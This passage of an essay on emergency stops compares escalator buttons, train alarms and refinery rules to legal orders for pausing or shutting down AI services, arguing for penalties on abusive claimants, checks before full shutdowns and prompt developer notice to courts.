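Screening has its own risks. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalators' stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Even a marked button may go unused. In February 2026, people walked past a man trapped on a Boston escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit worker stopped it, and he later died. Boston's transit authority then encouraged riders to use the buttons,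 and when the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes.

Whether penalties are enough depends on the damage from one misuse, the chance of catching the person responsible and that person's ability to pay. Claimants in court have to identify themselves, so penalties are more likely to work on them than on pranksters, but they can also gain far more. If a shutdown would bring a competitor $15 million in new customers and courts punish one abusive claimant in ten, the penalty has to exceed $150 million to deter it. Injunction bonds and sanctions are seldom that large, and forgers may never be identified.

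Penalties therefore work best for narrow, reversible stops, such as pausing one account for a day. A claimant who wants to shut down a whole service or delete a model should also have to pass a check first. California's refinery rules similarly let any employee recommend shutting down a unit because of a safety hazard, but give the qualified operator in charge the authority to order it.

Modern train alarms also combine the two approaches. Perez explains that the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop at once or continue to the next platform, where passengers can leave safely. The passenger can always raise the alarm, but a trained person decides whether to stop when an immediate stop might make things worse.

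A developer that holds an order for checking should tell the court and the claimant at once that it has received the order, what it has already paused and when it will decide on the rest. Otherwise, the judge may assume that the developer is defying her and order the full shutdown that the check was meant to avoid. Checking a train alarm before acting on it can fail in a similar way if nobody tells the passengers what is happening. When a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but saw little response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. In 2023, about 100 passengers left a train at Clapham Common in similar circumstances.
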